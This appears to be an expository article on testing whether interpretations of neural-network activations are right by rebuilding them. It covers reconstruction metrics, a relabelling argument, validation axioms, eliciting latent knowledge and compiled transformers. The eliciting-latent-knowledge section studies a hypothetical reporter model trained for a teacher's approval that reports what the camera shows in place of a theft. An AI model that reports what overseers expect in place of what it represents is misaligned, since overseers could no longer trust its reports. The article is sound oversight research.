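# Testing whether neural network representations are understood by rebuilding them

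## What it means to test understanding by rebuilding

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained neural networks work internally. Training adjusts a network's weights, which may number in the billions, until the network does well on its training data, so nobody writes the rules it follows. Anyone with access to the model can inspect the resulting calculations, but they are hard to explain. Researchers therefore propose interpretations of the parts, such as that one unit detects curves in images or that a certain pattern of numbers represents the state of Texas.

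An interpretation of this sort can sound right and be wrong. Researchers often name a unit after what the inputs that excite it most have in common, then check the name by how well it predicts the unit's activity on other text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that this check cannot distinguish what the unit does from something merely correlated with it, a weakness that researchers at OpenAI had already conceded. Intervening on the network is a stronger check. In a case that Šekrst and Geld take as their benchmark, researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced an internal feature associated with Texas with one associated with California. The model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence about one feature on one prompt, and it took a great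 deal of human work.

Researchers can also check an interpretation by using it as a set of instructions to build something, then comparing the result with the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld in tying understanding to compression. On this view, a person understands a set of observations if they have an explanation that is shorter than the data and lets them reproduce the data or predict more of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi caution that a zip file also compresses its contents and restores them exactly, yet it is far from obvious that it helps anyone understand them. Successful rebuilding is therefore not enough to show understanding, and a good deal depends on how the researcher did it.

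### Activations, representations and encodings

A neural network processes its input in steps called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, or vector, into another, and the vector it produces for a given input is called an *activation*. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector for each. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its own results to them. The running total at each token is called the *residual stream*. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, studies activations from the residual stream at layer 24 of the language model Qwen3-8B, each taken at a single token position.

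A much smaller network is enough to introduce the other terms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses a task called hierarchical equality, which can be illustrated with photographs of faces. The network receives two pairs of faces. It should answer "yes" if the faces match in expression in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation at a middle layer has just three entries. The brightness entry is +10 for bright photographs and −10 for dark ones. The left-pair entry is +1 if the faces in the left pair match and −1 if they do not, and the right-pair entry follows the same rule for the right pair. The later layers compare the two pair entries and ignore brightness.

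Which of these entries represents something? The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria in 2023, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase them for an activation h(x), computed from an input x, and a property Z:

- *Information.* The activation correlates with Z. Formally, the mutual information I(h(x); Z) is high enough that one could train a probe, a small classifier, to read Z off the activation.
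- *Use.* The network relies on that information for its task, so that removing it by an intervention makes performance worse.
- *Misrepresentation.* The activation can be wrong about Z. Copying the relevant information from an input that has Z into the activation for an input that lacks it should, predictably, make the network more likely to treat the second input as having Z.

The left-pair entry meets every criterion. It tracks whether the left-hand faces match, the network's answer depends on it, and an experimenter who copies in a +1 from another set of photographs can make the network respond to two different expressions as if they were the same. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes such a case, in which a circuit misrepresents two inputs as equal and the error helps explain the network's wrong output. The brightness entry is ten times larger than its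 neighbours and carries perfect information about the photographs, but it represents nothing for this task because the network does not use it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation from the list, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's successes or failures by itself, so a test for representation can do without it. The paper also objects to tying the criteria to a particular task, because this makes claims about representation less general. For rebuilding, however, the possibility of error is worth keeping, because a description of an activation has to match what the network represents, even when the network is wrong about the input. If the network represents two different faces as the same, the correct description of the left-pair entry is "same", even though that would be a wrong description of the photographs.

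The example also shows the difference between an activation's contents and its encoding. The *contents* here are that the photographs are bright, the left-hand pair matches and the right-hand pair does not. The *encoding* is the rule that turns those contents into numbers, such as writing a match on the left as +1 in a certain position. A differently trained network could have the same contents but write a match as −1 or spread it over all three entries. A *specification* is a statement, in words, code or formulas, from which someone can build the thing it describes. The list of contents above specifies the contents of one activation, but a builder also needs the encoding to produce the vector (10, 1, −1).

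### What one can rebuild, and how to score it

Researchers can rebuild a single activation, a component, or an entire network. They rebuild an activation from a description of what it represents. Natural language autoencoders do this with two trained models, one that turns the activation into a passage of English and one that turns the passage back into an activation. To rebuild a component, such as a neuron or a whole layer, researchers specify its output for every input, build a part to that specification, and put it into the original network. They might replace an entire network with a program or with weights set by hand.

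For activations the usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. Write h for the original activation, ĥ for the rebuilt one, h̄ for the mean activation over the test set, and E for the average over that set. Šekrst and Geld give the formula:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the numerator is the average squared distance between original and copy. The denominator is the error of a system that always returns the mean. An FVE of 1 means exact recovery, and 0 means the copies are no better than the mean.

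Another score comes from running the original network with the rebuilt part in place and measuring how much worse it gets at its task. The loss L is the quantity that training pushes down. For a network that gives probabilities it is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct answer. The score is the difference

ΔL = L(network with the rebuilt part) − L(original network)

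and zero means no damage. Since a ΔL of 0.3 means little without a scale, researchers often divide the improvement over a crude replacement by the largest improvement possible: (L_mean − L_rebuilt) / (L_mean − L_original), where L_mean is the loss after substituting the mean activation.

The plainest score is sameness of behaviour, the share of inputs on which the rebuilt system f̂ and the original f give the same output:

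agreement = (number of inputs x with f̂(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs)

These scores can differ widely. For the face network, we can assume that bright and dark photographs are equally common, that each pair matches half the time, and that these three features vary independently. The mean activation is then (0, 0, 0), and the average squared distance from it is 100 + 1 + 1 = 102. We can also assume that the later layers multiply the two pair entries and pass the product through a logistic curve, so that a product of 1 gives "yes" a probability of 99 per cent, 0 gives 50 per cent, and −1 gives 1 per cent. With this setup, we can compare three attempts at rebuilding the activation.

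| Rebuilt activation | FVE | ΔL | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness right, both pair entries set to 0 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 50% |
| Brightness set to 0, both pair entries right | 0.02 | 0 | 100% |
| Brightness right, both pair entries at half strength | 0.995 | 0.27 | 100% |

The copy with the pair entries set to zero recovers 98 per cent of the variance but loses everything the network uses, so its answers are no better than chance. The copy without brightness scores very poorly on FVE but leaves the network's performance unchanged. Halving the pair entries gives the best FVE of all and never changes which answer is more likely, but it lowers the network's confidence from 99 to 76 per cent, which raises the loss without affecting agreement. On the rescaled measure, that copy recovers about 61 per cent of the loss. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse a saying among interpretability researchers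 that one only ever interprets a network at a given precision and by a given metric, and here the choice of metric reverses the ranking of the first two copies.

A rebuilt network can agree with the original on every output and still compute those outputs differently. A program that counts the matching pairs and answers "yes" if the count is even gives the right answer on every input, as the face network does. But it never keeps separate records for left and right, and a count of one doesn't show which pair matched. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs *behavioural faithfulness*. They reserve *explanatory faithfulness* for an explanation whose intermediate values closely match the model's activations, layer by layer. The counting program has only behavioural faithfulness. Šekrst and Geld make the corresponding point about trained stand-ins for a network. If two mechanisms always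 yield the same output in the tests, a test of outputs must count them as equally faithful.

### From description to working model

The idea that an interpretation should produce something that runs is not new. Chris Olah, an early and influential researcher in the field, compared interpretability to decompiling. He imagined that the resulting code might be as long as the Linux kernel but still faithful to the network and readable by people. A colleague at OpenAI suggested a working criterion for faithfulness, that the interpretable version should be able to replace the original without affecting final accuracy.

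AI safety researcher Beth Barnes turned this idea into a procedure in "Reverse-engineering using interpretability", posted on the Alignment Forum on 29 December 2021 (GreaterWrong, 2021). Interpretability tools, automated where possible, are used to describe what each component of a large, untrusted network does. People read the descriptions, change anything they think the network shouldn't be doing, and write down the design they want. They then build a new model from this design, one component at a time. Each new component is a small model trained to imitate a human carrying out the described function. For a low-level component, people might mark which regions of an image contain edges. For a higher-level one, they might take a description of where the windows, wheels and car bodies are and describe where the cars are likely to be. Finally, they train a single network to imitate the whole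 assembly, so that it takes less compute to run.

Barnes thought the main benefit of building a new network from an interpretation was that wrong descriptions should make it perform badly, because it does what the descriptions say. If someone only audits the original network, a wrong interpretation may hide a danger. As she acknowledged, her argument assumes that a model trained on human labels imitates them.

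She proposed a modest first experiment that would take the best-understood vision models and test how many components one can replace with code, a person, or a model that relates images to text. For a curve-detecting neuron, a person might look at the picture and choose the number the neuron should output. For a dog neuron, the person would look only at the activity of the labelled neurons in the previous layer. The experiment would measure how far accuracy falls over perhaps a hundred images.

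She acknowledged several difficulties. To perform comparably to the original, the rebuilt model would need an account of nearly everything the original does, which may be more than auditing requires. Human labels and computation would be expensive. Choosing the size of the pieces is also hard. If each description covers only a trivial step, such as "this part computes the AND of two inputs", the rebuilt model can still perform well, but nobody learns what the network is doing overall. If the pieces are large, people may be unable to describe them exactly or to compute them at all. Perhaps the worst difficulty is that the network may use concepts that people do not have. People could then reproduce a component only by copying its arithmetic, without learning its purpose.

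Lucius Bushnaq, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo, set a stricter standard in *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, a public discussion from September 2023. He dismissed most published interpretability as stories told after the fact, such as "this part correlates with dogs". He argued that someone who really knew the algorithms inside a language model could write a Python program that handled language decently, without training a neural network. He expected this to be possible because networks with more weights than training examples still do well on new data, which suggests that the algorithm they run has a much shorter description than the weights. His opponent, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, doubted it because linguists have spent decades writing down the structure of language, and their rules always leave cases out. Researchers had described a circuit in the language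 model GPT-2 that only chooses between two names in a sentence, and even that description was long and did not account for all of the model's performance. Bushnaq did not defend such work. The only reverse-engineering he would accept as probably right was of a small network, studied by Neel Nanda, that does modular addition.

In a later note, Bushnaq compared himself to a seventeenth-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla, who needs to learn the principle of the combustion engine before a list of every plate and cable. For language models, the equivalent would be a sketch of Python code that could talk and that Bushnaq could write himself, without a numerical optimizer. Some who replied suspected that no such principle exists and that a language model is mostly a collection of rules of thumb. Another asked how much loss of performance he would tolerate, over how wide a range of abilities,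 and in how many lines of code, which again raises the problem of choosing a measure. Even if Bushnaq wrote such a program, it would prove only that he understands one way of talking, and GPT-4 might use another.

Still, a strength of both proposals is that any success has to come from the description, because the people who stand in for Barnes's components work from it and Bushnaq rules out fitting altogether. Tests on the activations of large language models rarely have this strength, because nobody can write out an activation vector by hand. Researchers instead train a model, the reconstructor, on pairs of descriptions and activations. The reconstructor can learn the encoding from its training data without anyone knowing what the activations encode. It may then produce accurate activations from false descriptions, as long as the descriptions are false in a consistent way.

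## What a successful reconstruction proves in theory

### The relabelling argument

Suppose a researcher has a set of inputs x, the activation h(x) for each input, and a description d(x) of each activation. A reconstructor R turns each description into a vector, with an average squared error of E‖h(x) − R(d(x))‖². The researcher then replaces the descriptions according to a fixed rule π, which changes "cooking" to "law", "law" to "sport", and so on, and never gives two different descriptions the same replacement. The new description of x is π(d(x)), which may be false for every input in the set.

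R does badly on the new descriptions. But a researcher who retrains it can get a reconstructor R′ that reverses the exchange and then does what R did. In symbols, R′ = R∘π⁻¹, where π⁻¹ is the reverse of π and comes first. For every input,

R′(π(d(x))) = R(π⁻¹(π(d(x)))) = R(d(x))

The rebuilt vector is the same as before, so the error and the FVE are unchanged. ΔL and agreement also depend only on the rebuilt vector, so they don't change either. If a verbalizer writes the descriptions, it can make the exchange when it writes them, and the pair will score as well as a pair whose descriptions are true. The error alone therefore cannot determine what the descriptions mean.

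The argument assumes that the exchange merges no descriptions, that the reconstructor can represent R′, and that training finds it. It does not show how often training leads to false descriptions in practice. Researchers could investigate that in experiments where they falsify the descriptions on purpose.

A hypothetical example illustrates the argument. Suppose a network represents the topic of a text by one of four vectors, and someone moves each vector's label to the next vector.

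| Activation | True label | Shifted label | Refitted reconstructor returns | Reconstructor frozen on true labels returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | cooking | law | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | law | sport | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | sport | music | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| (0, −1) | music | cooking | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

If the topics are equally common, the mean activation is (0, 0) and the activations' average squared distance from it is 1. The refitted reconstructor makes no error, so its FVE is 1 even though every label is false. The frozen reconstructor returns a vector 90 degrees away from the correct one, so its squared error is 1² + 1² = 2 on every text. Its FVE is 1 − 2/1 = −1, worse than always guessing the mean.

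The reconstruction error measures how well the descriptions distinguish different activations. Suppose the describer has only two words, one for cooking and law and another for sport and music. The best reconstructor returns the midpoints (½, ½) and (−½, −½), which gives an FVE of 0.5. If one word instead covers cooking and sport and the other covers law and music, both midpoints are (0, 0) and the FVE is 0. A high FVE is therefore good evidence that the descriptions carry information about the activations, but not that their words have their usual English meanings.

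### Unseen combinations

A reconstructor could reach an FVE of 1 on the four topics by memorising a table. A harder test uses descriptions that the reconstructor has never met but whose parts it has. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a network represents whether a text is in French, whether it is a question and whether it is formal, and that its encoding is additive. Write F, Q and S for the three attributes, each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

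h = (1, 0, 0) + F·(2, 1, 0) + Q·(0, 2, 1) + S·(0, 0, 3)

A reconstructor of this additive form can work out all eight possible activations from four examples, such as a text with none of the attributes and three texts with one attribute each. Subtracting the first activation from each of the others gives the three vectors to add. For a formal question in French, which was not among the examples, the reconstructor correctly predicts (3, 3, 4). The choice of examples matters because four informal texts would not show what formality adds.

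Success on the other four combinations rules out a memorised table, which has no entries for them. It also rules out nearly all false labellings. Of the 8! = 40,320 ways to permute the eight descriptions, only 48 allow an additive reconstructor to be exactly right on all eight activations. These combine the 6 ways of permuting the attribute names with the 8 ways of reversing yes and no. One of the 47 false ones is a consistent swap, in which every French text is labelled a "question" and every question is labelled "French". A reconstructor refitted to these labels learns that "question" adds (2, 1, 0) and "French" adds (0, 2, 1), and it predicts the unseen combinations perfectly.

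So this kind of prediction is evidence that the descriptions divide the activations into the same parts as the encoding does, but it doesn't show which name belongs to which part.

### What can break the symmetry

The relabelling argument works because nothing fixes what the labels mean, and the reconstructor adapts to whatever labels it is given. A researcher can fix their meaning by assigning them with an outside rule. For instance, a language detector can label the French texts before anyone looks at an activation. "French" then means whatever the detector picks out, and nobody can swap it with "question" afterwards. If a reconstructor does well with such labels on new texts, the activations must vary with the labelled property.

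This fails when attributes are correlated. If every French text in the data is a question and every English text is a statement, the labels "French" and "question" apply to the same texts, and the vector that the reconstructor learns for "French" may encode only that the text is a question. Researchers can fix this by including French statements and English questions, but they have to think of the confusion first. An outside rule also describes the input, so its label will be wrong for the activation whenever the network misrepresents the input, as the face network can. There is also no simple rule for many interesting claims, such as that a model is planning a certain rhyme.

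Another safeguard is to use a reader that was not trained on the pairs, such as the frozen reconstructor in the table. It exposes the shifted labels because it learned elsewhere what "law" stands for. But it must have learned this from other pairs, and someone had to vouch for their labels. Correlation weakens this safeguard too. In the French example, a frozen reconstructor given the swapped names makes errors only on texts with exactly one of the two attributes, where the squared error is 6. If each attribute holds for half the texts and all three are independent, the FVE is 0.37. If nine texts in ten are either French questions or neither French nor questions, and formality is still independent, the FVE rises to 0.89, although the names are still swapped. People can read English without training on any pairs, but they can only compare a description with other things they can read, such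 as the network's input and output.

The researcher can also limit what the reconstructor can learn. In the four-topic example, suppose the reconstructor starts from the correct vector for each word and may then apply only a linear map, which always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors. It cannot repair a swap of cooking and law that leaves sport and music alone, because moving (1, 0) to (0, 1) forces (−1, 0) to move to (0, −1). But it can repair the one-step shift, which is a quarter-turn of the plane. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four labels, a linear map can repair 8, including the arrangement that needs no repair. Such limits let the test detect relabellings that distort the geometry of the activations, but not those that preserve it. They can also make a true description fail the test, if the network's real encoding is more complicated than the limit allows. Researchers use control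 tasks and measures of description length to try to judge how much a trained map has learned for itself.

### Matching the intermediate steps

Perhaps a false account can reconstruct a single activation but would fail if it had to cover the whole computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness requires a match at every layer. The explanation should capture the network's "ur-explanation", their name for the ideal account of how the network computes its output from its learned representations.

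The relabelling argument applies even to this standard. The intermediate values of a human-readable explanation are words or symbols, while the activations are vectors, so comparing them requires an encoding. The definition does not specify where this encoding comes from. If the researcher may fit a separate encoding at each layer, an explanation with its labels permuted matches the activations just as well as the original explanation does.

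Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a matching explanation is probably right. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, made by Hilary Putnam and others, that the success of our best theories at predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Similarly, it would be a remarkable coincidence for an explanation to predict the activations at every layer without roughly describing what the network does.

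According to the relabelling argument, a reconstruction can succeed without coincidence even when the explanation's labels are wrong. A reconstructor trained on permuted labels learns the permuted code, so it also succeeds on new inputs. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the activations to count as representations under causal interventions, which can expose some wrong labels. Suppose an explanation labels (1, 0) "law", but when an experimenter copies (1, 0) into the network while it processes a text about sport, the network starts generating text about recipes. The label is clearly wrong, because relabelling the activations doesn't change what the output is about. This test helps only with representations that have recognisable effects on the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the significance levels researchers use in practice may be much too weak to establish that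 an explanation is faithful in their sense.

### The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a more detailed standard using ideas from abstract interpretation, a branch of computer science that analyses programs by running simplified versions of them. The paper divides a network N into components and pairs it with a human-readable program P that has the same number of steps. At each stage i, an *abstraction* map αᵢ turns the network's activations into the symbols that P uses, and a *concretization* map γᵢ turns the symbols back into activations. The map γᵢ is a reconstructor, and αᵢ acts as a verbalizer that produces symbols instead of English.

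A valid interpretation should satisfy four axioms at every stage. N≤ᵢ stands for the first i components of N, N<ᵢ for those before component i, and N>ᵢ for those after it. The same notation applies to P.

| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(N≤ᵢ(x)) = P≤ᵢ(α₀(x)) | Run from the start, network and program reach the same symbolic state |
| 2. Component equivalence | αᵢ(N≤ᵢ(x)) = Pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(N<ᵢ(x))) | Given the network's own previous state, one program step yields the network's next state |
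| 3. Prefix replaceability | N(x) = N>ᵢ(γᵢ(P≤ᵢ(α₀(x)))) | Replacing everything up to stage i with the program leaves the output unchanged |
| 4. Component replaceability | N(x) = N>ᵢ(γᵢ(Pᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(N<ᵢ(x))))) | Replacing component i alone leaves the output unchanged |

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by counting the test inputs on which the condition fails. They report the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval, so the reported ε is slightly above zero even when the condition holds on every test input.

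Axioms 1 and 3 are there because errors can build up. If each step is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability of an error after k steps is only guaranteed to be at most kε. With ε at 0.01, that bound reaches 1 after 100 steps and so guarantees nothing. Palumbo and colleagues took a working interpretation and replaced each clause in its first step with a random one 1 per cent of the time. The results of testing later components in isolation did not change, but the full program disagreed with the network's answer in 3.2 per cent of cases, up from 1.3 per cent.

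The interpreted model was a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₃", and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables meets all of them. Each formula had ten clauses and at most five variables, so there were at most 32 assignments to try. The model was right on 99.76 per cent of test formulas. According to the interpretation, its first block collects the symbols into clauses. In the second block, 34 of the 512 hidden neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and the output layer outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough. The estimates of ε below are for a version of the interpretation that uses small decision trees to describe when each neuron is active.

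| Stage | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Neurons that test assignments | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Output | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

The clauses matched on every test formula if "x₀ or x₁" counts as the same clause as "x₁ or x₀". If the order has to match too, ε is 0.849. The neurons are harder to describe, and the trees got at least one of the 34 wrong for about 18 per cent of formulas. A simpler description, which lists the assignments that activate each neuron, was wrong for 31 per cent. Comparing only outputs would still have favoured the simpler description, because when Palumbo and colleagues replaced the real neurons with each description, the simpler one changed the output on 0.3 per cent of formulas and the trees changed it on 1.3 per cent.

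Correlated attributes may explain some of the disagreement between the two descriptions. According to the simpler method, neuron 10 is active if any of three assignments satisfies the formula. The decision tree uses only one of them. Each of the other two differs from that one in a single variable, so it will often satisfy the same formulas. The simpler method may list these two only because of that correlation.

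Palumbo and colleagues also tested Neel Nanda and co-workers' interpretation of a network that adds two numbers a and b modulo 113, which Bushnaq had accepted as probably right. According to this interpretation, the network represents a and b as sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines these into the sine and cosine of the sum, and picks the answer c that fits best. The interpretation satisfied the axioms with an ε of 0.0003, again a perfect match on the test inputs. But this test treated two states at the middle stage as equal whenever they had the same effect on everything downstream. When the researchers instead rounded the values to one decimal place, ε was 1, which is total failure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this interpretation as one that might count as explanatorily faithful, so whether it matches the activations depends a good deal on what counts as a match.

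The axioms alone cannot distinguish a program from a relabelled version of it. We can relabel a program that satisfies them by exchanging the symbols at one intermediate stage according to a rule π. The step before that stage then ends by applying π, the step after it begins by applying π⁻¹, and the two maps become α′ = π∘α and γ′ = γ∘π⁻¹. All the conditions hold for exactly the same inputs as before, with the same ε.

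Using a program instead of a table of labels helps, because any exchange of labels has to appear in the program, where a person can read it. In a table, "law" has no meaning beyond the vector paired with it, but a symbol in a program also has a rule that computes it from the input and later steps that use it. If those steps don't correct a false label, it will usually make the output wrong, and the output can't be relabeled. For example, suppose someone swaps sine and cosine in only the first step of the modular-addition program. Refitted linear maps could absorb the change at both intermediate stages, but the program would then choose the c that minimizes the sum of the cosines of the angles for a + b + c, which is generally the wrong answer.

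What a successful reconstruction proves also depends on how researchers obtain the maps. For 2-SAT, Palumbo and colleagues obtained each clause's vector by running the network on ten copies of that clause, with each copy shielded from the others. They did not fit the vector to a label, so fitting could not have hidden a false label. For modular addition, they learned linear maps from data, so a successful reconstruction does not rule out any relabelling that a linear map can undo. Even the hand-made maps contain some tuning. In 2-SAT, a neuron counts as active above 0.5, but its reconstructed version has to be set to 2. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons with the decision trees changes the output on about a quarter of formulas.

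Palumbo and colleagues use two interpretations that always give the same output to show how much the restriction to linear maps can matter. At an intermediate step, one passes on a positive number x and the other passes on 1/x. Earlier tests that swap activations between inputs cannot tell the two apart. Neither can the axioms if α and γ can be any functions, because the maps can then take the reciprocal. If the maps must be linear, the axioms separate the two interpretations, since a straight line meets the curve y = 1/x in at most two points. Palumbo and colleagues add that an analyst would in any case prefer the interpretation that leaves less of the computation to the maps. This is reasonable for a map that only takes a reciprocal, but it helps less when the reconstructor is itself a large neural network, because it is hard to see how much of the computation the network is doing.

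They also sketch a stronger requirement as a goal for future work, that compiling the program should yield a network with the same weights as the original. This would remove the fitted maps, but it wouldn't settle every question of naming, since compilers generally ignore variable names.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The same worry appears in AI safety research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it represents about the world even when people cannot check the answer. In the standard thought experiment, a model called the predictor forecasts what will happen in a vault that holds a diamond. Researchers train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions in English from the predictor's activations, rewarding it when it agrees with a human teacher. If thieves take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the predictor may represent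 the theft, but the teacher sees only the video and says the diamond is still there.

One difficulty, which Barnes raised, is that the predictor may use concepts people do not have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think people could learn some of these, given a good explanation. Others, which they call alien concepts, might be beyond human understanding. They conjecture that little or nothing important to a network's behaviour depends on alien concepts. They give no argument for this, but they think interpretability is intractable if even the weaker form of the conjecture is false.

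The word "jade" is a simple example of the mismatch. Until the nineteenth century, people used it for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A predictor in 1763 might distinguish them and predict that a chemical process will turn one into the other. If the teacher asks whether the jade will still be in the vault, "yes" is correct but omits the change. To address this, the reporter could work out its answer under every reasonable refinement of the word and add a warning if the answers differ. In a rebuilding test, a gap in the vocabulary encourages private codes. The word "jade" does not specify which of two vectors a reconstructor should return. If the verbalizer writes "old jade" for one mineral and "new jade" for the other, the reconstruction improves, even if age has nothing to do with the difference.

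The other difficulty is that a reporter can make the teacher's answers true by choosing what the words refer to. Suppose the reporter is honest in the narrow sense that it links each English phrase to something in the predictor's activations and answers accordingly. Training then searches for links that make the teacher's answers true. If "the diamond is in the vault" refers to the predictor's representation of the diamond's location, the teacher's answer after the theft is false. If it refers to the predictor's representation of what the camera shows, the answer is true, so training favours that link. In the extreme case, the reporter could invent links to suit each answer. Gödel's completeness theorem says that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for building one from the sentences alone. The theorem does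 not guarantee that a particular network contains the materials for such an interpretation, or that training would find it. But training for the teacher's approval does not require the reporter's links to match what the activations represent in the predictor.

A reporter of this kind is less constrained than a reconstructor. The reconstructor has to match the activations, so its descriptions must at least carry information about them, although nobody checks whether the descriptions are true. A teacher checks the reporter's answers, but the reporter doesn't have to preserve the information in the activations. By contrast, someone who learns a foreign language from translated sentences can check their understanding against both the original and the translation.

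Asking more questions and preferring simple reporters could plausibly rule out the wilder misinterpretations, such as linking "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, because an accidental correspondence will eventually produce a wrong answer. These measures do not rule out an interpretation that reproduces the teacher's mistakes, since every further answer from the same teacher supports it. Additional questions also test nothing if their answers follow logically from earlier ones.

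Replacing the teacher's opinions with the truth would remove those mistakes, but someone would then have to establish the truth about matters that people cannot check, which is close to automating science. The truth is also the wrong target if the aim is to learn what the predictor represents, because a reporter that always gave true answers would misdescribe the predictor wherever the predictor is wrong.

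A more promising reply is to have interpretability experts train the reporter on small parts of the network, which they can examine directly, before it moves on to larger ones. The teacher could also change the predictor's activations in known ways, without telling the reporter, and check whether the reporter's answers change as they should. Both methods make the reporter's success depend on the network's structure, but the reporter would copy any systematic errors the experts make.

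Researchers could also follow a concept from when it first appears in training. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and others passed it on. Similarly, if a network is about to train on pictures of cats for the first time, researchers can look for a new part that responds to cats, name it, and track it as training continues. The name would then be based on a recorded event outside the reporter's training. But this takes a lot of work, and the name could become wrong if later training changes what that part does.

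## Networks written from a specification

Palumbo and colleagues hope that interpretations will one day compile into the original network's weights. Compilers that turn a program into the weights of a working network already exist. Their output needs no fitted reconstructor, because the people who wrote the compiler chose the encoding. But a compiled network may work quite differently from one that learned the same task.

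### From a program to activations

A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. At each token, every attention head takes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones. MLP layers process each token's vector separately. In 2021, Weiss and co-workers designed a programming language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), around this division.

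A RASP variable holds one value per token. On the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. An *elementwise* operation changes each value separately, as an MLP layer does, so 3 × `indices` is [0, 3, 6, 9, 12]. A program combines information from different tokens with two operations, *select* and *aggregate*, which together act as an attention head. Select compares two sequences and records, for each position, which positions pass a test. Aggregate averages a variable over the positions that passed. Suppose in a three-token input, position 0 selects only itself, position 1 selects nothing, and position 2 selects positions 0 and 1. Aggregating the values [10, 20, 30] then gives [10, 0, 15].

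Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, introduced a compiler of that name, which turns RASP programs into transformer weights in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with a node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each variable could take. There are finitely many, because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. Translate each operation separately, using a library of blocks that people engineered by hand. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and select-aggregate pairs become attention heads.
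4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after those it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The main example in "Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" is a program that computes, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An elementwise step sets a variable `is_x` to 1 where the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere. A select-aggregate step then averages `is_x` over the current token and all earlier ones, and stores the result as `frac_prevs`. The network compiled from this program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including a constant 1 and a dimension for the marker that opens every sequence. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

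On the input "xacx", the first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture has to start with one. The first MLP layer looks up each token in a table and writes `is_x`. The second attention layer spreads its weight evenly over the tokens so far, except the opening marker, and writes the average of `is_x`. The last MLP layer also does nothing.

| Token | `is_x` | Attention weight on each token so far | `frac_prevs` |
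|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

So the final activation at "c" has a 0 in the `is_x` dimension and a 1/3 in the `frac_prevs` dimension, and the other twelve dimensions hold the code for the third letter. Anyone who has the program and knows the compiler's rules can write this vector out by hand, which nobody can do for a trained language model.

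Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs that sort numbers and check whether brackets balance. They say that training could in principle produce the resulting weights, but that the weights may not be realistic. A compiled network therefore proves that a transformer can run a given algorithm, but not that a trained transformer does.

### Right answers from different values

People can also set weights without a compiler. In the forum post *Teaser*, a hobbyist writing as MadHatter reported choosing all the weights of several small transformers by hand. One translated English into French on a toy collection of about 150 sentences, another classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and another classified their sentiment. MadHatter described the work as similar to programming but harder, and hoped that understanding a language model in such detail would help people predict how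 it might misunderstand them.

One commenter described a similar attempt as a caution. They had hand-coded a network that always chose the best action in a gridworld, a simple maze made of squares, but a network that learned the task by gradient descent used a very different algorithm. The networks differed partly in their Q-values, which estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. The hand-coded values were often nearly equal, because the commenter only needed the best action to have the highest value. Training pushed the learned values further apart, because this reduced the loss even where it didn't affect which action was chosen.

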